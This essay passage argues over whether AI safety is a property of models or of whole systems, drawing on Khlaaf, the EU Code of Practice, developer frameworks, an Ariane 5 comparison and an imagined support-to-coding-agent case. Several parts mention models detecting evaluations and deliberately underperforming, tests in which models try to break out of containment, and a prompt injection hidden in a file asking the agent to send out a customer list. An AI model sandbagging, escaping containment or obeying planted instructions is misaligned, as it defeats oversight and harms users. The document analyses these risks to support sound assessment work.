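In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying its context. One of their examples is phishing, in which emails trick people into opening harmful links. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, with the harm in the linked web page, which the model never receives. A developer could stop its model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

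Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument also applies to many other failures, though less strongly, and they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. They still see some use in testing models.

Roel Dobbe, who works on technology policy at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's work to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes safety as an emergent property that engineers can control only across all of a system's social and technical elements. His 2025 reply to the International AI Safety Report is titled *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

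Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, turns the idea into a procedure. She borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in bad weather. For AI systems, she proposes that assessors describe five things:

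- the application, such as law, health or finance;
- the people who use the system, supervise it or appear in its data;
- the routes by which data enter the system and its output leaves;
- characteristics such as age, disability and language that often determine who suffers harm;
- the assets at stake, including data, equipment and money.

Khlaaf's method requires assessors to consider every category, even one where they see no risk. That rule might have helped on Ariane 5, where the partners stopped examining the horizontal bias (BH) because they thought it was safe. Khlaaf admits that estimating the likelihood of each harm is still an open problem, so her method is better at finding hazards than at measuring them.

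*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires an assessor to justify the claim that the system works without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". The claim doesn't cover other uses.

Even a tightly restricted system is safe only in a particular context. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an extreme example of restriction, an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. Its mistakes are harmless when the app is just a toy, but they could cause serious harm if a school kitchen used it to keep pork away from an allergic child.

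### The case for assessing models

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so its developer cannot assess every product that customers may build with it, many of which do not exist yet. Khlaaf points to aviation, where authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. She thinks whoever deploys a general model should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and that evaluators don't need to test the model on every conceivable task first.

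This is a good answer for a company that knows what it is building, but it does not cover people who never declare their use, such as criminals who want help with an attack. If they obtain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, they can run it in a system without filters or monitoring. Once a developer has published the weights for download, changes to its own products no longer protect anyone from misuse of the copies.

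In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system, and that blanket rules in favour of either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted some exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

The strongest practical argument for assessing models is that one assessment can cover many pipelines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how. Assessors first try to elicit everything the model can do by improving its prompts, tools and scaffold and giving it more computing time. They then add a safety margin for abilities they may have missed.

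In simplified form, let M be the model's best score on a test of some dangerous ability across all the scaffolds the assessors tried, m the margin, and T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. The assessors can clear the model if

M + m < T

Suppose M is 40, m is 15 and T is 60. M + m is 55, which is below T, so the model passes. The result holds for every pipeline in which the model scores 55 or less, including pipelines that nobody has built yet. If somebody finds a scaffold that raises the score to 65, the assessment no longer holds.

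Choosing the margin m is difficult. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's best scores in two harnesses differed by about 37 points, so a tester who had tried only the lower-scoring harness would have needed a margin at least that large, and 15 points would not have been enough. However, those puzzles don't measure a dangerous ability, and ARC Prize did not choose its Standard harness to get the highest score.

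Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect developers to do too little to elicit their models' capabilities. A developer that built the best possible attack pipeline might find that its model could help attackers and that it had no way to prevent this. They think it is in the developer's interest not to find out, and they want third parties to lead such tests. The Code partly answers this objection by requiring independent external evaluators for most models it covers.

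The formula also assumes that more ability means more danger. This is reasonable for tasks like writing computer viruses, because a model that fails with good tools will probably fail with poor ones. The assumption doesn't hold for accuracy and bias. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold improved some safety scores and lowered others, and a badly built scaffold can always lose more of the question. No amount of elicitation can therefore set a limit on how badly a model may perform in a poor pipeline.

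A measure that ignores the pipeline completely leaves out even more. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed shared limits on the capabilities of future AI systems, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI wants to combine it with other evaluations.

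The two sides are partly answering different questions. Assessing the model is the better way to find out what the most capable attacker could do with it, because this doesn't require a list of attackers. Assessing the whole system is better for predicting accidents in a particular product. The system side therefore has the stronger case on accidents caused by interactions between components.

### How a model differs from an inertial unit

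The comparison with Ariane 5 supports assessing the whole system, but a language model differs in important ways from the rocket's inertial reference system (SRI).

OpenAI has no complete specification for its models. Its nearest equivalent to the SRI's specification is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect it. A customer who builds on such a model does not know exactly what to rely on, which makes reuse riskier, but the lack of a complete specification doesn't make the model itself any worse. A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an online essay, compares this to a metal rod in a car. The car is just as safe with the rod whether or not a safety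 standard for rods exists, but the commenter would think it unwise to use the rod without one.

A specification can also create false confidence, as the SRI's did. A customer who knows that a model has no full specification has less excuse for skipping the test.

Anyone who knew the limit of 32,767 and the scaling of BH could have checked by arithmetic whether a new trajectory would exceed it. Nobody can find such a limit by inspecting a language model because, as Khlaaf puts it, its design determines how it learns and not what it learns. This is probably the most serious difference between the two cases, and it counts against carrying an assessment over to a new use.

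When a component's limits are unknown, records of its earlier use could partly substitute for knowing them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for deriving a system's operating conditions from data alone. Even a crude version would have helped on Ariane 5. If engineers had plotted the highest horizontal velocity recorded on Ariane 4 at each second of flight, they could have seen that the new trajectory would exceed it soon after lift-off, without knowing about the 16-bit format. Conversations are harder to compare than a single quantity like velocity, because somebody must first decide which features to record, such as length, language or the presence of computer code, and may leave out the one that matters.

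A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers and one clean run shows very little. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1 per cent of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. By contrast, one simulated flight of the SRI on Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed its fault.

The same randomness can make a second copy of a model more useful than Ariane 5's standby unit was. If a model is wrong at random 10 per cent of the time, whatever the question, two independent copies will both be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. A second copy adds nothing, as on Ariane 5, if the model always gets the same tenth of questions wrong. Real models presumably fall between these extremes, and a developer can find out where by asking the same questions repeatedly.

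A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an SRI would have processed artificial signals on a test bench exactly as it processed real ones in flight. The Code lists the ability to detect tests among the capabilities that can create risk, and its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. This possibility weakens every assessment, including one of the whole pipeline, so a developer also needs to monitor the model in use.

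An AI model's ability to recognize its environment can also help. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, one model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The inertial reference system (SRI) reused on Ariane 5 could not detect that it was on a different rocket from the one it was designed for.

Rerunning a model in a new pipeline costs far less than flying a rocket, as the size of Gringras's study suggests. The low cost is a strong reason to retest, and it removes much of the excuse for testing a substitute instead of the real component.

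Thorough tests still take time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the severe risks it covers. At that rate, a developer would need about 80 years to assess a thousand customers' products one after another, but each customer could run a smaller test of its own. Tests of capable agents also need containment. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now isolates its research systems from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A customer with a small budget cannot easily do the same.

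### European rules on carrying an assessment over

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build from them. Model developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter covers "systemic" risks such as large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, not a support assistant that promises refunds by mistake.

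Although the chapter covers models and not systems, its signatories agree to consider the software into which others may build the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They must also update their report on the model when they have grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

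- access to additional tools;
- more computing power while the model runs;
- a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into systems;
- a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one.

An unchanged model in a new pipeline can therefore require a new assessment. Signatories must also record in advance their assumptions about how others will integrate the model and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. These are effectively assumptions of use, though they are not called that. The developer's tests must also match the expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

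The weak point is that signatories keep a description of how others integrate the model only "insofar as" they are aware of it, and a developer with thousands of business customers will not know about most new pipelines.

The Code also lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment of another model if the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must know enough about how it works, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For each risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

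1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference between the models, including a difference in their tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The developer of a qualifying model does not need to use independent external evaluators or publish a summary of the model's report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

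The rule seems to apply even when the weights are unchanged. Under the Code, a model with different tools is a different version, and these comparisons are between single versions. On that reading, a developer that gives an assessed model access to a command line has created a new version, which must meet the third condition.

The Ariane 4 SRI shows where such a test could go wrong. The unit reused on Ariane 5 was almost the same, so it would have passed a comparison of scores. Its engineers believed that BH had a large margin, so they might also have said that they foresaw no new danger and knew of no relevant difference. Those two conditions depend on what somebody foresees or knows. The benchmark condition does not, but the ranking of models can change with the scaffold, as it did in Gringras's sycophancy test.

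Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, including its intended tasks and the kinds of system that can include it. This information resembles the safety manual for a car part. Developers of open models under free licences are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Outside the Act's high-risk uses, no rule requires companies that build on a model to confirm each assumption, whereas the FAA's circular on reusable components requires this in aviation.

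Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. A shop that turned its support assistant into a program for ranking job applicants would come under this rule, because the Act counts recruitment as high-risk. If the shop turned the assistant into a coding agent, it generally would not, although the model's inputs and powers might change far more. The duties for high-risk systems also take effect later than those for general-purpose models.

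### Triggers in the developers' own frameworks

The three largest developers' frameworks mainly respond to changes in the model. Early versions of two of them set numerical triggers for retesting. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Until its policy changed in 2026, Anthropic's figures were a fourfold increase and six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation. A customer who puts the same model into a new pipeline does not change its effective compute. Anthropic's six-month rule could account for better scaffolds, but only with a delay.

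Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets rules for the scope, timing and external review of Risk Reports. The policy has changed considerably since 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also centres on capability levels, which Google commits to detecting throughout a model's lifecycle. The April 2026 version adds tracked capability levels in certain domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

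OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering reuse. It applies to new frontier models and also to significant changes in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as a release of its weights, if the changes mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

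In November OpenAI described a further rule, which requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The stages are research in closed environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outside customers. At each stage OpenAI considers whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A model can therefore face a new review because it gains access to more, even if its weights are the same. But all outside customers belong to a single stage, so the rule does not require a separate review of each customer's pipeline.

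Even a rating of a model's capabilities depends on assumptions about its surroundings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates Astra as critical for cybersecurity because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI had first said only that Astra might reach this level, and changed its assessment after further evaluations.

### From support chat to coding agent

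An imagined shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions. It tested the assistant in 3,000 conversations and found no harmful answer. Another team then puts the same model, unchanged, into a coding agent that reads the shop's program files, edits them and runs commands. The table lists assumptions behind the first assessment that an integrator has to check, drawn up using Khlaaf's categories and the Code's list of risk sources.

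| Assumption of use | In the coding agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the version that the shop tested, with the same settings | The same, if somebody checks which version the supplier provides | Holds |
| People write to the model in English | The shop's programmers do too | Holds |
| Everything the model reads comes from the shop or its customers | Files, web pages and error messages by strangers also reach it | Breaks |
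| A person reads each answer before anything happens | The scaffold runs the model's commands directly | Breaks |
| The model can look up orders but cannot change anything | It can edit and delete files | Breaks |
| A conversation has at most 20 exchanges | A job may take hundreds of steps | Breaks |
| The output filter recognises harmful answers | The filter looks for insults and private data and ignores dangerous code | Breaks |
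| A wrong answer affects one customer, who can complain | A wrong edit can affect every customer at once | Breaks |
| The scaffold passes on the whole request | It may split the job between workers or drop old messages | Unknown |

Six of the nine assumptions break. The clean record gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, on harmful answers in the old use. Even if this bound still applied to each step of the agent's work, longer jobs would raise the risk. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step and independent steps, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is

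1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

The bound does not apply, though, because most of the agent's inputs are unlike anything in the 3,000 conversations.

The shop can rely on the model developer's assessment for the risk that somebody uses the agent for a serious cyberattack, if the developer gave the model good coding tools when measuring its hacking ability and added a sufficient margin. That assessment doesn't show whether the agent will delete the shop's order database by mistake.

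The shop can deal with a broken assumption by testing or by changing the pipeline. If the agent works on a copy of the files and a programmer approves every change before it takes effect, a person is again reading the output first, and a wrong edit reaches customers only if the programmer misses it. This slows the work, but may take less effort than proving that the agent never makes a dangerous edit.

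No such change restores the assumption about who wrote the text, because the agent has to read files to be useful. Somebody could hide an instruction in a file, such as "send the customer list to this address", and the model might follow it. The shop would have to plant such instructions and count how often the model follows them. If it followed none in 300 trials, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1 per cent, but only for the kinds of instruction the testers thought of.

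Like most such lists, this one was written with hindsight. The assumption that the scaffold passes on the whole request comes from Gringras's study, and a team that had not read the study could easily have left the assumption out.
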